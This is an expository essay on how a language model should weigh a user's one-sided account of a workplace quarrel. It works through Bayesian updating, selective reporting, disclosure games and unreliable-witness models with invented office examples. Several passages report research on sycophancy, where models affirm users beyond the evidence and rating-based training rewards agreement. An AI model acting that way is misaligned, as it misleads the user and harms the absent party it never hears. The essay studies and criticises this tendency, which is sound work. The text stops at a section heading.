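# How a language model should update on evidence that only a biased narrator supplies

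## What is the problem when an assistant hears only one person's account?

People who fall out with a partner, a neighbour or a colleague can describe the quarrel to an AI chatbot and ask what to do. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes personal advice and support as the most frequent use of such models. The model's only source for what happened in a quarrel is typically one of the people involved. How far the model should believe that person is partly a question about probability and partly one about testimony, the knowledge people get from one another's word.

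Suppose a woman suspects that a colleague is trying to get her dismissed, and she reports incidents to an assistant over several weeks. She says he left her off the invitation to a planning meeting and corrected her figures in front of their manager. A week later he stopped talking when she walked into the kitchen, and then the manager gave him one of her clients. At first she asks whether this seems odd, but by the end she asks how to protect herself before he succeeds. She is the narrator, the user whose account is the assistant's only source. He is the absent party, whom the assistant never hears. The suspicious interpretation is that he is deceiving or harming her, but more ordinary explanations are possible. He may be careless with invitations, her figures may have been wrong, and the client may have asked for a change.

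The assistant hasn't heard the colleague's version, in which the meeting was perhaps about a project the narrator had left. It also hasn't heard about the uneventful days, when he sent her the invitation as usual or said good morning and went back to work. Such days are unreported occasions, times when an incident could have happened but the narrator mentions none. The assistant can't check the story either, whereas a friend who heard it might know the office, or meet the colleague at a party and form a view of him.

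Some users see this problem themselves. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) reports interviews with 17 young adults in the United States, aged 20 to 25, about using chatbots to cope with distress. One said that people give a chatbot only "a small snapshot of what's going on with them"; another did not want it to make the other person feel like a villain. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such worries are, but an assistant that hears only one person's account lacks information whether or not users worry about it.

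### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a listener. The prior is the probability that the listener gives a hypothesis before hearing the account. Suppose the assistant starts at 5% for the suspicious interpretation (an invented figure, like the others in this example). Odds compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio measures what the evidence is worth: how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

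odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

or, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a colleague who wanted her gone would leave her off a given invitation 30% of the time, and a colleague with no such aim would do so 10% of the time, through oversight or because the meeting did not concern her. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that the colleague wants her gone rise from 1:19 (5%) to 3:19 (about 14%). The missing invitation is some evidence for the suspicious interpretation, but that interpretation is still much less likely than not.

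The ratio of 3 applies to a missed invitation, but the assistant has only received a message about one. It needs to compare the probability of receiving that message if he is plotting against her with the probability of receiving it if he is not. A narrator who reports every slight and no kindness may well send such a message either way, and the ratio can fall well below 3 once the assistant accounts for the unreported occasions.

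### What a model's "belief" means

Saying that a model believes something at 14% can mean that it states that probability when a researcher asks for it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, and treats the stated probability as a commitment in the model's output, without assuming anything about an inner state. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead poses a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter, rotating the options so that any bias towards a position cancels out.

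A model's stated probabilities are of little use if they are unrelated to what it then does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical diagnosis tasks by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. The decisions carried some information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities left out, though only a little in the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked each model 16 questions about every case, in settings including kidney-disease screening and the party game Werewolf, and inferred one underlying degree of belief from the answers. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred belief. Weaker models did much worse. Neither study looked at personal quarrels in which the person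 asking has a stake in the answer, and stated probabilities could match the model's behavior less closely there.

Users usually ask for advice rather than a probability, and advice presupposes an interpretation of the situation. Cheng and colleagues give the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?", where simply offering tips presupposes that the coworker is difficult. Similarly, if the narrator asks how to protect herself before he succeeds, a plan for countering him makes sense only if the suspicious interpretation is likely enough to act on. So a model's belief can mean either the probability that a researcher elicits from it or the interpretation that its advice presupposes.

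An assistant can help a narrator without believing her account. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as true in one's planning without judging it to be true. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) explains that a person can accept a claim at will and for practical reasons, but cannot decide to believe it. A lawyer may accept a client's story in this sense. An assistant might draft the narrator's letter to the personnel department as she wants it and, if she asked, tell her that it gives the suspicious interpretation a 14% probability. But she will probably not ask, and may take the letter as a sign that the assistant agrees with her.

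### Four places where a sincere account can go wrong

A narrator who believes everything she says can still mislead the assistant, because her account depends on what she noticed, remembered and told, and on how she interpreted it. The result is selective reporting, which means passing on only part of what one observed, whether on purpose or not.

A narrator can report only what she has noticed. She learned of the meeting because she missed it, but people have no reason to note an invitation that arrives as usual. Someone who has started watching a colleague will also notice more of his silences.

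Telling a story also changes how the narrator remembers it. In four experiments reported in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000), people read a story, wrote a biased letter about one of its characters, and later tried to remember the original. The letters contained more of the details that suited their purpose, and their slant affected what people could recall afterwards. A narrator who writes to an assistant every week about what her colleague has done is writing something similar. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, people also normally recall more than they recount, and the details they leave out may disappear from later tellings because they were not rehearsed.

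What people tell depends on whom they are telling. In *Spinning the stories of our lives*, participants recorded how they told others about events in their own lives. They labelled 61% of their retellings as distorted, meaning that they had exaggerated, omitted, played down or added something, but only 42% as inaccurate. They therefore considered at least 19% of the retellings distorted but not inaccurate. A listener's reactions may also matter. One interviewer in *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of childhood maltreatment differ?* noted that the details became worse as the interviewer expressed more sympathy, and suspected invention. That is one person's impression, and the details may have been true, since people often withhold the worst until they feel safe.

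The narrator and her colleague would differ most in how they interpret what happened. *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990) compares people's written accounts of being angered with accounts of angering someone else. People who had been angered tended to describe the act as arbitrary or incomprehensible and as part of a long history of continuing harm, while those who had angered someone generally found their own behaviour understandable and treated the matter as closed. The accounts described different incidents, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, the colleague might remember one wrong figure that he corrected one morning, while the narrator remembers the second move in a campaign against her.

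None of this makes her account false. *Defending the narrative self* accepts that people's stories about their lives are selective, interpretive and reconstructive, but argues that this doesn't necessarily make them inaccurate. If he is plotting, she may have picked out exactly the incidents that matter.

### The narrator who withholds on purpose

Now suppose that he apologised for the missing invitation the same afternoon, and that she leaves this out because she wants her complaint to damage him. Her silence about his response counts against her, since she would have mentioned anything that helped her case. A direct question may also expose the omission. If the assistant asks whether he ever explained himself, she has to admit it, dodge or lie. The sincere narrator isn't aware of any such fact, so she can search her memory, find nothing, and honestly say so.

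Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) suggest that language models may have difficulty being vigilant about a speaker's motives. Such vigilance would help a model with a narrator who is trying to deceive it, but does little when the narrator is sincere and the distress is real.

Sincerity is also a poor guide to who is harming whom. *You Want to Catch the Biggest Thing Going in the Ocean*, a qualitative study of people who had stalked an intimate partner, found a shared view across their accounts that nobody was listening to their side of the story. A heartfelt grievance told to an assistant could therefore come from the person doing the harm.

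### Believing too much and believing too little

Samanta and colleagues illustrate both errors with a patient who reports the "worst pain ever". A hypochondriac with a minor ailment and an accurate reporter in a critical state could both use those words.

If the assistant believes the narrator too much, the colleague suffers much of the harm. He may face a complaint, or a manager's doubts, over something he did not do, and he cannot defend himself in a conversation he doesn't know about. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants said ChatGPT's agreement made him more confident when he confronted someone, though he also said it had once told him he was in the wrong, and he apologised. The narrator also loses her peace of mind and perhaps a working relationship she needs. If the assistant believes her too little and the plot is real, she suffers nearly all of the harm. She loses time to prepare,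 and the assistant has in effect told her that she is imagining things.

The user can object to the model's answer, but the colleague she describes has no way to rate it, and developers train models partly on ratings. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier work in which human raters scored affirming responses higher, as did preference models, which developers train to predict such ratings. Training on these scores pushes a model towards believing the user too much. Its answers can also leave out the absent person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a sycophantic model mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than a non-sycophantic one, and much less often prompted the user to consider that person's perspective.

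The probability at which the assistant should act on the suspicious interpretation depends on the action. Smolin and Wilder use a standard rule from decision theory. If missing a true case does r times as much harm as acting on a false one, the assistant should act once the probability exceeds 1/(r + 1). Keeping a dated record of incidents does almost no harm to an innocent colleague, so r might be 9 and the threshold 10%. For a formal accusation, r might be only 2, which raises the threshold to 33%. A probability of 14% exceeds the first threshold but not the second, so the assistant can help her keep the record and advise her against accusing him. The rule's fairness depends on the value of r, and an assistant that ignores the colleague's losses will set the threshold for accusing him too low.

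### Over-updating and sycophancy

Over-updating means raising a probability by more than the evidence warrants, given who supplied it and how they selected it. A model could make this mistake in weighing evidence even when it has no one to please, for instance if it were reading the narrator's messages as a stranger's diary.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition of sycophancy, the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition works well enough for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities. In the office dispute, the assistant has no access to the truth, so its response has to be judged by the support available at the time. Shapira and colleagues argue for that standard in general, because an unsupported assertion can happen to be true and credible evidence can point the wrong way.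 On this standard, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user beyond what the evidence supports. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word because a sycophant flatters for advantage and a model has no advantage to seek. The point about motives is fair, but it doesn't affect this definition, which covers only how the model responds.

An assistant can be sycophantic without explicitly agreeing with the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift results in a loss of what the paper calls epistemic integrity, such as a failure to examine a premise or to keep uncertainty in view. Proceeding as if an unexamined premise were true can meet all three conditions. Revising an answer on new evidence does not meet all three, and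 neither does warmth on its own.

An assistant can say "I can see why the meeting upset you" without changing its estimate of how likely a plot is. Measures of sycophancy can miss this distinction between acknowledging a feeling and accepting a claim. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took human replies telling people on a Reddit forum that they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to sound more receptive. The rewritten replies kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored as substantially more sycophantic on common measures.

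Atwell and colleagues test for sycophancy separately from ordinary updating. They ask a model for a probability after giving it some evidence, then ask again with a third party's opinion added, and again with the same opinion presented as the user's own. Any extra shift in the last case comes from the user being the source. They also compare the model's final probability with the one that Bayes' rule yields from the model's own stated prior and likelihoods, so they don't need to know the true answer. With a one-sided account, a model could treat the reported incidents as a fair sample, apply Bayes' rule correctly and pass this second check, yet still believe the account far too much.

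Reducing agreement is therefore not enough. According to *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a model's answer should both stay the same when someone merely asserts authority and change when the evidence changes. Shapira and colleagues found these hard to separate in practice. They gave four recent models factual multiple-choice questions and added a claim that endorsed one of the answers. Wrong claims from the user shifted the models by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that much of the deference is updating and has little to do with an audience. In a comparison where half of the claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the claim came from a more credible source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Factual quizzes are very different from office quarrels,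 but a model that hardly changes its answer for anyone will score well on a sycophancy test and would leave the narrator unprotected if her colleague really were plotting.

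## How much is selected evidence worth?

The value of the narrator's message about the missed invitation depends on the circumstances in which she would have sent it. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips four, six and nine came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

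It depends on why the speaker mentioned those three flips. Zack Davis works out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the speaker chose flips four, six and nine before seeing how any of them landed, each head doubles the odds and the probability comes to about 89%. If the speaker mentions every head and no tails, then the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%. The report is true and identically worded in both cases, so a speaker who mentions only heads can badly mislead a listener who thinks the flips were a fair sample.

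So a listener should update on the fact that the narrator said this, given how she chooses what to say. Let x stand for everything that happened between her and her colleague, and m for the message she sends. The probability of the message if the suspicious interpretation H is true is

P(m | H) = Σ P(x | H) × P(m | x), summed over every possible x

and the same sum with "not H" gives its probability if he is innocent. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the message. P(m | x) is the selection term, the probability that she sends this message when x is what happened. It does not mention H because she cannot see his intentions, only what he does. A credulous listener ignores the selection term and treats the incidents in the message as a fair sample of x, while a vigilant listener tries to estimate it.

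### Six slights in thirty days

Suppose the narrator and her colleague work together for 30 days. The probability that he slights her on a given day is 0.3 if he is trying to get her dismissed and 0.1 if he is not. These figures are again invented. She reports slights on six of those days.

For a credulous listener, each slight multiplies the odds that he is plotting by 3, so six slights multiply them by 3⁶, or 729. Odds of 1:19 become 729:19, which raises the probability from 5% to about 97%.

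A vigilant listener who believes that she reports every slight will conclude that the other 24 days passed without one. A day without a slight has probability 0.7 if he is plotting and 0.9 if he is not, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.78. One such day hardly matters, but 24 of them nearly cancel the six slights:

(0.3 / 0.1)⁶ × (0.7 / 0.9)²⁴ ≈ 729 × 0.0024 ≈ 1.75

The odds become 1.75:19, which is about 8%.

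If she had reported three slights in the 30 days, her complaint would have counted in his favour. The ratio would be about 0.03, and the probability would fall from 5% to under 0.2%, because an innocent colleague would produce three slights in 30 days on average and a plotting one about nine. A credulous listener would have gone from 5% to 59% on the same three reports.

All of this depends on the number 30, which the narrator probably never mentions. With six reported slights and a prior of 5%, the answer changes with the number of occasions as follows:

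| Days on which a slight could have happened | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he is plotting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | 97% |
| 10 | 267 | 93% |
| 20 | 22 | 53% |
| 30 | 1.75 | 8% |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.7% |

Six slights support the suspicion if there were 32 occasions or fewer, and count against it if there were 33 or more.

An assistant that doesn't know the number of occasions has to spread its probability over several possibilities. Suppose it thinks 10 days and 30 days equally likely. The formula averages the probability of the message under each hypothesis and then divides, which gives a ratio of about 2.5 and a probability of about 12% that he is plotting. Averaging the two ratios, 267 and 1.75, would wrongly give about 134. The correct ratio is much closer to 1.75 because an innocent colleague would slight her exactly six times with a probability of only about 0.01% in 10 days, against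 roughly 5% in 30. If he is innocent, then, there were almost certainly 30 days. If the choice is between 30 days and 60, the ratio is about 0.38 and the probability that he is plotting drops to 2%.

The narrator may be unable to prove that she has left nothing out, even if she wants to. In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, Lou (2023) studies a speaker who can prove each result he shows but cannot prove that he has shown them all. Similarly, the narrator could forward six rude emails from her colleague, but they wouldn't show how many polite ones he had sent.

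The calculation also assumes that she reports every slight. If she reports only half of them, chosen at random, a day she does not mention may have had a slight too, so her silence about it is weaker evidence that nothing happened. The ratio for six reports in 30 days rises from 1.75 to about 50, and the probability rises to 73%. If a narrator forgets or plays down much of what happens to her, her case is therefore stronger than it would be if the same list were complete.

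The opposite happens if she has many slights to choose from and gives the assistant six examples, which she can do whenever there were at least six. Over 30 days, six examples are still decent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 13, because an innocent colleague would seldom have given her that many. Over 100 days, an innocent colleague would have given her at least six about 94% of the time and a plotting one practically always, so the ratio is 1.06. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, derive a general version of this result for a speaker who sees N pieces of evidence and can show at most K. As N grows and K stays the same, what the listener can learn eventually falls to nothing.

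The calculation also makes two less obvious assumptions, that the days are independent and that the innocent rate of 0.1 is right for this office. If one deadline made him curt for a week, five slights in that week are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. If everyone in the office is brusque and an innocent colleague gives offence on 20% of days, six slights in 30 days have a likelihood ratio of about 0.46, which lowers the probability that he is plotting.

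### When silence is evidence

Economists have studied selective reporting mainly as a game between a speaker who wants to persuade and a listener who wants the truth. In these disclosure games, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot make it up. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, the customer has reason to wonder about any charts the salesman chose not to show.

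Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this kind of suspicion can force full disclosure. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, explain the reasoning, which economists call unravelling. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, in equal numbers, and each can choose whether to post its grade. If customers assume that a restaurant with no posted grade is average, a 3, then the 4s and 5s gain by posting theirs. The remaining restaurants are 1s, 2s and 3s, with an average of 2, so the 3s post as well. The average falls to 1.5, so the 2s post too. Only the 1s still post nothing, so customers are right to assume that any restaurant without a posted grade is a 1.

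The reasoning fails if some restaurants have never been inspected and cannot prove it. A silent speaker may then simply have no news, so speakers with bad news can stay silent and pass for those with none. Ronald Dye introduced this possibility in 1985, and Farina and colleagues describe a line of models, starting with his, that explain why speakers keep concealing things.

In the office dispute, suppose the narrator wants the assistant on her side, and would mention the list of people invited to the meeting if it showed that her colleague had left out only her, but not if it showed that he had left out half the team. Before she says anything, the two possibilities are equally likely. If the assistant knows that she has seen the list, her silence about it means that he left out half the team. If there is only a 40% chance that she has seen it, her silence raises the probability of that innocent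 explanation from 50% to 62.5%. The assistant could ask whether she has seen the list, and if she honestly said no, the probability would be 50%.

These models only partly fit a sincere narrator. The speaker in a disclosure game knows the truth and chooses reports for their effect, while a sincere narrator believes what she says, and much of the selection happened before she began to type, in what she noticed and remembered. In the 30-day calculation, the 24 unmentioned days count the same whether she hid them, forgot them or never noticed them, as long as the selection term is the same.

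Scepticism achieves less when a narrator has left something out because she never noticed it. A restaurant can answer customers' suspicion by posting its grade, and the threat of that suspicion drives unravelling in the models. The narrator can't produce a record of mornings she didn't notice, so an assistant that treats her silence as an admission will judge her unfairly. Her evidence also depends more on who reports it than the evidence in the models does. "He stopped talking when I walked in" already contains her view of why he stopped, whereas an inspector's grade is the same whoever reads it out.

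*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* points out that a listener can spot one dishonest reporter because that person's reports differ from everyone else's, but that this check fails when well-meaning people all leave out the same kind of thing. An assistant hears about many quarrels from the person who feels wronged, so a narrator who never mentions the uneventful days will look normal compared with the others.

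Speakers with a clear incentive to mislead don't always do so. Farina and colleagues paid experimental subjects to persuade a receiver that a hidden state was high. Most came close to showing the most favourable evidence they had. A minority, whom the researchers call deception averse, did this only when the state really was high. When it was low, they held back favourable evidence to avoid giving a false impression. A listener who assumes that every speaker is trying to mislead will misread this minority.

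### Credulous and vigilant listeners

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates a credulous listener and a vigilant one. The credulous listener assumes that the speaker wants to inform, so it learns fast from a speaker who does but is easily misled by one who only wants to persuade. The vigilant listener considers what else the speaker could have said. It learns more slowly but recovers the truth more accurately, even from a speaker who only wants to persuade.

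The office figures illustrate that delay. Starting from 5%, a credulous listener passes 95% at the sixth slight, which comes after 20 working days on average if the colleague is plotting. A vigilant listener who also counts the uneventful days needs about 38 days at the average rate. So if the narrator is right, vigilance delays belief in her by nearly four weeks, which could be most of the time she has to prepare. If she is wrong, the credulous listener still becomes just as certain, because that listener counts only slights and even an innocent colleague eventually commits six. This takes 60 working days on average.

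Vigilance can also make people believe a conclusion less after hearing a weak argument for it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. For example, a prosecutor who calls a single witness, with only circumstantial evidence, may leave the jury more inclined to acquit than if nobody had testified. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) explains this with a selection term, which is the probability that the speaker would choose this piece of evidence in each possible state of the world, given how much the speaker wants to persuade. The listener takes the evidence at face value if the speaker has no desire to persuade, but expects the best evidence available if that desire is strong. In that case, weak evidence implies that nothing better exists.

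One experiment tested this with a game in which a judge has to say whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above or below five inches. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer" and another if the judge says "shorter", and each may reveal one stick. Of the 723 participants, 67% expected a contestant to show the most extreme stick first. When the contestant arguing for "longer" revealed a stick of only six inches, or the rival one of four, these participants moved away from that contestant's side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. This was reasonable, because if the longest of the five sticks is six inches, the average is probably below five. Participants who did not expect the most extreme stick stayed at 50.1. The two groups were defined by participants' own answers, so some other difference between them, such as how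 hard they were trying, could partly explain the result. Still, a model with this split fitted the judgments better than models that left out the contestants' motives.

What the assistant should infer from an incident therefore depends on why the narrator chose it. Suppose she says that her colleague is destroying her career, and her example is that he stopped talking when she came into the kitchen. If she says this is the worst thing he has done, it counts against her claim. It doesn't count against her claim if it is simply what happened this morning, or if she is holding back something worse because she doesn't yet trust the listener. The assistant can't tell which inference to draw if it hasn't asked whether this is the worst incident or the latest.

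### How well people correct for selection

People make such corrections, at least when they can see the speaker's motive. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites work in which an optimal Bayesian model best described how much people trust an adviser whose interests they know. People correct much less reliably when the speaker has no obvious motive and part of the evidence is missing.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of six legal disputes. Some read the arguments of both sides, and others read only the plaintiff's or only the defendant's. All of them guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had found for the plaintiff. The one-sided readers knew that the jurors had seen more, because the instructions said so and the experimenters repeated it for each case. The missing arguments were also easy to predict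 and contained no new facts. Even so, students who had read only the plaintiff's side guessed 12.3 jurors on average and those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, compared with 11.3 for those who had read both.

A shift of one or two jurors in 20 isn't large, but the people who read only one side were also more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave slightly narrower ranges than people who had read everything. One side's account is coherent, and that seems to make people feel certain. The bias was greatest where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is when a listener most needs to hear the other side. The paper mentions a messy divorce, as described by one of the spouses, as an everyday example. The students had an easier task than the assistant has, because the narrator's colleague could probably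 add facts as well as arguments.

Jin and colleagues found a similar failure in a simple game. One player sees a number and either reveals it or says nothing, and the other player guesses it. The first player earns more when the guess is high and the second earns more when it is accurate, so by the logic of unravelling, silence should mean the lowest number. Participants played 45 rounds with changing partners and took both roles, so they knew from their own play which numbers a player might withhold, but they kept guessing too high when the other player said nothing.

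Guessers did better when they were told how often senders had revealed each number, or when they were shown the true number after every round. Telling them the average of the revealed numbers did not help. In the version they published in 2021, Jin and colleagues likewise found that many people are not sceptical enough about silence unless they get repeated feedback. An assistant that advises on office quarrels rarely gets feedback, because the narrator may never learn whether her colleague was plotting, and if she does, she has little reason to come back and report it.

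Partial candour doesn't seem to make listeners wary either. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could reveal two attributes instead of one. Senders expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more sceptical. A narrator who volunteers one unflattering fact about herself might gain more trust than she should.

People do discount selected evidence, but not enough. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, receivers saw one or three pieces of evidence, which senders had picked from a pool of between one and 50. Receivers trusted the same evidence less as the pool grew, as they should in theory, but still trusted it too much. Their errors were about the same size whether a sender had hidden evidence or cherry-picked it. The experimenters had told them the size of the pool, which a narrator usually doesn't tell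 the assistant. People who correct too little when they know the size of the pool are unlikely to do better when they have to guess it.

When Brenner et al. asked participants to rate the relative strength of the opponent's side, most of the neglect disappeared. An assistant could similarly consider what the colleague might say before it answers. This would recover the arguments anyone could predict, but not the facts that only the colleague knows.

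Giving both sides equal room can also cause errors. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* suggests that two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer, because one or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, show how this fails when the listener averages the evidence presented. In their example, a fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows 9s, the other shows 4s, and a listener who sees equal numbers of each arrives at 6.5. Similarly, an assistant that asked the narrator to match each of her six slights with one good day would conclude that half the month was bad, when 24 of the 30 days were fine.

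Yudkowsky warns that knowing about selection can also become an excuse for ignoring evidence one dislikes. People who already know a dispute well have probably heard their own side's best arguments, so an unwelcome fact should still move them, even if an opponent picked it. He advises caution for someone hearing a case for the first time and from one side only. The assistant is in that position, but six slights in 30 days still have a likelihood ratio above 1, and six slights within six or ten days would be strong evidence.

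### Is exact updating possible at all?

The formula for the likelihood of a message sums over everything that could have happened. Thirty days, each with or without a slight, have about a billion possible histories. The calculation was easy only because the days were independent, so only the number of days with a slight mattered. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argues that in general no reasoner with limited computing power can do the sum exactly, even if it can easily predict what the speaker will say next.

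Demski sketches a proof that no listener can have all four of the following properties. For any list of statements that a computer program could generate, the listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list. It believes the speaker is honest, so it is certain of any statement the speaker has made. It never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. Finally, a program could compute its beliefs.

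Suppose the speaker recites theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. After enough of them, the listener is more than 50% sure that the speaker will go on to list every theorem. Since the listener trusts the speaker, it must already give each theorem a probability above 50%, including theorems it has not heard and could not prove. Any statement the axioms refute must then get less than 50%, because its negation is a theorem. A program that computed the listener's beliefs could separate the theorems from the refutable statements by checking whether each one's probability is above or below 50%. No program can separate them, so the listener's beliefs are not computable.

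Readers of the post disagreed about what had gone wrong. One blamed the honesty condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. This reader suggested that a reasoner whose hypotheses do not try to predict everything might be able to handle a weaker condition, that whatever the speaker says within the next thousand steps is true. Demski liked the idea but regarded it as a radical departure from the usual Bayesian treatment. Another reader doubted that the result had much to do with filtering, and thought the trouble came from asking a listener to work out now everything that an endless process will eventually produce, whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski insisted that the result does create a problem for the Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence, but agreed that as research it would be better framed as a result about learning in logic. In the post, Demski concedes that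 the standard method remains compelling in practice and that he has no realistic example of it failing.

The second reader's objection seems right for the office dispute, where the histories are finite and the reports aren't theorems. The argument is still a good reason to expect that a listener will often have to approximate, because inferring a report's causes can be far harder than predicting the report from them. But the assistant's main difficulty is that it doesn't know how the narrator chooses what to tell, and more computing power wouldn't provide that information.

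## Does the tenth incident count as much as the first?

The calculations so far allowed for what the narrator leaves out, but they assumed that every slight she reports happened. If she misreads her colleague once because he was in a hurry, only one report is wrong. But if she has come to read everything he does as hostile, that bias makes all ten reports doubtful, and the tenth can't correct it. Multiplying their likelihood ratios together as if the reports were independent can make a listener far too confident in her account.

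Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled this problem for scientific instruments, and philosophers have since applied the model to witnesses. The listener doesn't know whether the source is reliable and reports the truth, or is unreliable and answers at random, with the same probability of a positive report whatever the truth is. Each report therefore changes the listener's beliefs about both the hypothesis and the source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, accept that real people don't answer at random, but defend the assumption as a minimal one for a listener who has no idea how an unreliable source arrives at its reports.

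### Two kinds of narrator

Suppose the woman in the office reports one incident a week. With probability r she tracks events, meaning she reports an incident in exactly the weeks when one happens. An incident happens in a given week with probability a if her colleague is plotting and b if he is not. With probability 1 − r she does not track events, and reports an incident with probability c in any week, whatever he does. If she is already convinced that he is plotting, c may be close to 1, because nearly every week contains a short reply or a closed door.

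If the weeks are independent, a narrator who tracks events will report an incident in each of n weeks with probability aⁿ if he is plotting and bⁿ if he is not. For a narrator who does not track events, the probability is cⁿ in both cases. The assistant can't tell which kind of narrator it has, so it averages over the two kinds under each hypothesis and then divides:

likelihood ratio after n reports = [r aⁿ + (1 − r) cⁿ] / [r bⁿ + (1 − r) cⁿ]

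Take r = 0.7, a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and c = 1, which are again invented figures. After one report the ratio is (0.63 + 0.3) / (0.21 + 0.3), or about 1.8. A credulous listener, who is sure that she tracks events, would use 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and multiply by 3 again every week. Starting from a prior of 5%, the two listeners diverge quickly:

| Weekly reports in a row | Credulous listener's ratio | Ratio allowing for both kinds of narrator | Probability that he is plotting | Probability that she tracks events |
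|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 8.8% | 44% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.4 | 11.2% | 23% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.5 | 11.8% | 13% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4 | 11.1% | 7% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.8 | 8.7% | 4% |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 1.3 | 6.3% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are for the listener who allows for both kinds. For this listener, the first report multiplies the odds of the plot by 1.8 and the third by only 1.06. Each report from the fourth onwards lowers the odds slightly, and after ten reports the assistant should believe in the plot about as much as it did after one. By then, the credulous listener is 99.97% sure of the plot.

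The ratio falls because even a plotting colleague has quiet weeks. With a = 0.9, a narrator who tracks events would report something ten weeks running only 35% of the time if he were plotting, whereas a narrator who finds an incident every week would always do so. The unbroken run is therefore evidence that she doesn't track events. After ten weeks there is a 4% chance that she does, in which case he is almost certainly plotting. In the other 96% of cases her reports contain no information about him, and the probability that he is plotting stays at 5%. The overall probability that he is plotting is therefore 8.7%.

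Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in several settings where a hidden fault could affect every measurement. They cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant in a capital case if the judges unanimously found him guilty. They argue that agreement among all 23 judges is better evidence of a biased trial than of guilt.

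Belief can drop as early as the second report. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, raises belief only if

r a b + (1 − r) c (a + b − c) > 0

in the notation used here. The weekly figures satisfy this condition. The daily figures from the 30-day example, where a slight had probability 0.3 if he was plotting and 0.1 if he was not, fail it when r = 0.7 and c = 1. A narrator who reports a slight on Monday gives a ratio of about 1.4, and if she reports another on Tuesday it drops to 1.2. The effect is strongest, according to Bovens and Hartmann, when the source was doubtful to begin with, when an unreliable source would probably give positive reports anyway, and when the reported events are uncommon even if the hypothesis is true.

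### How much depends on c

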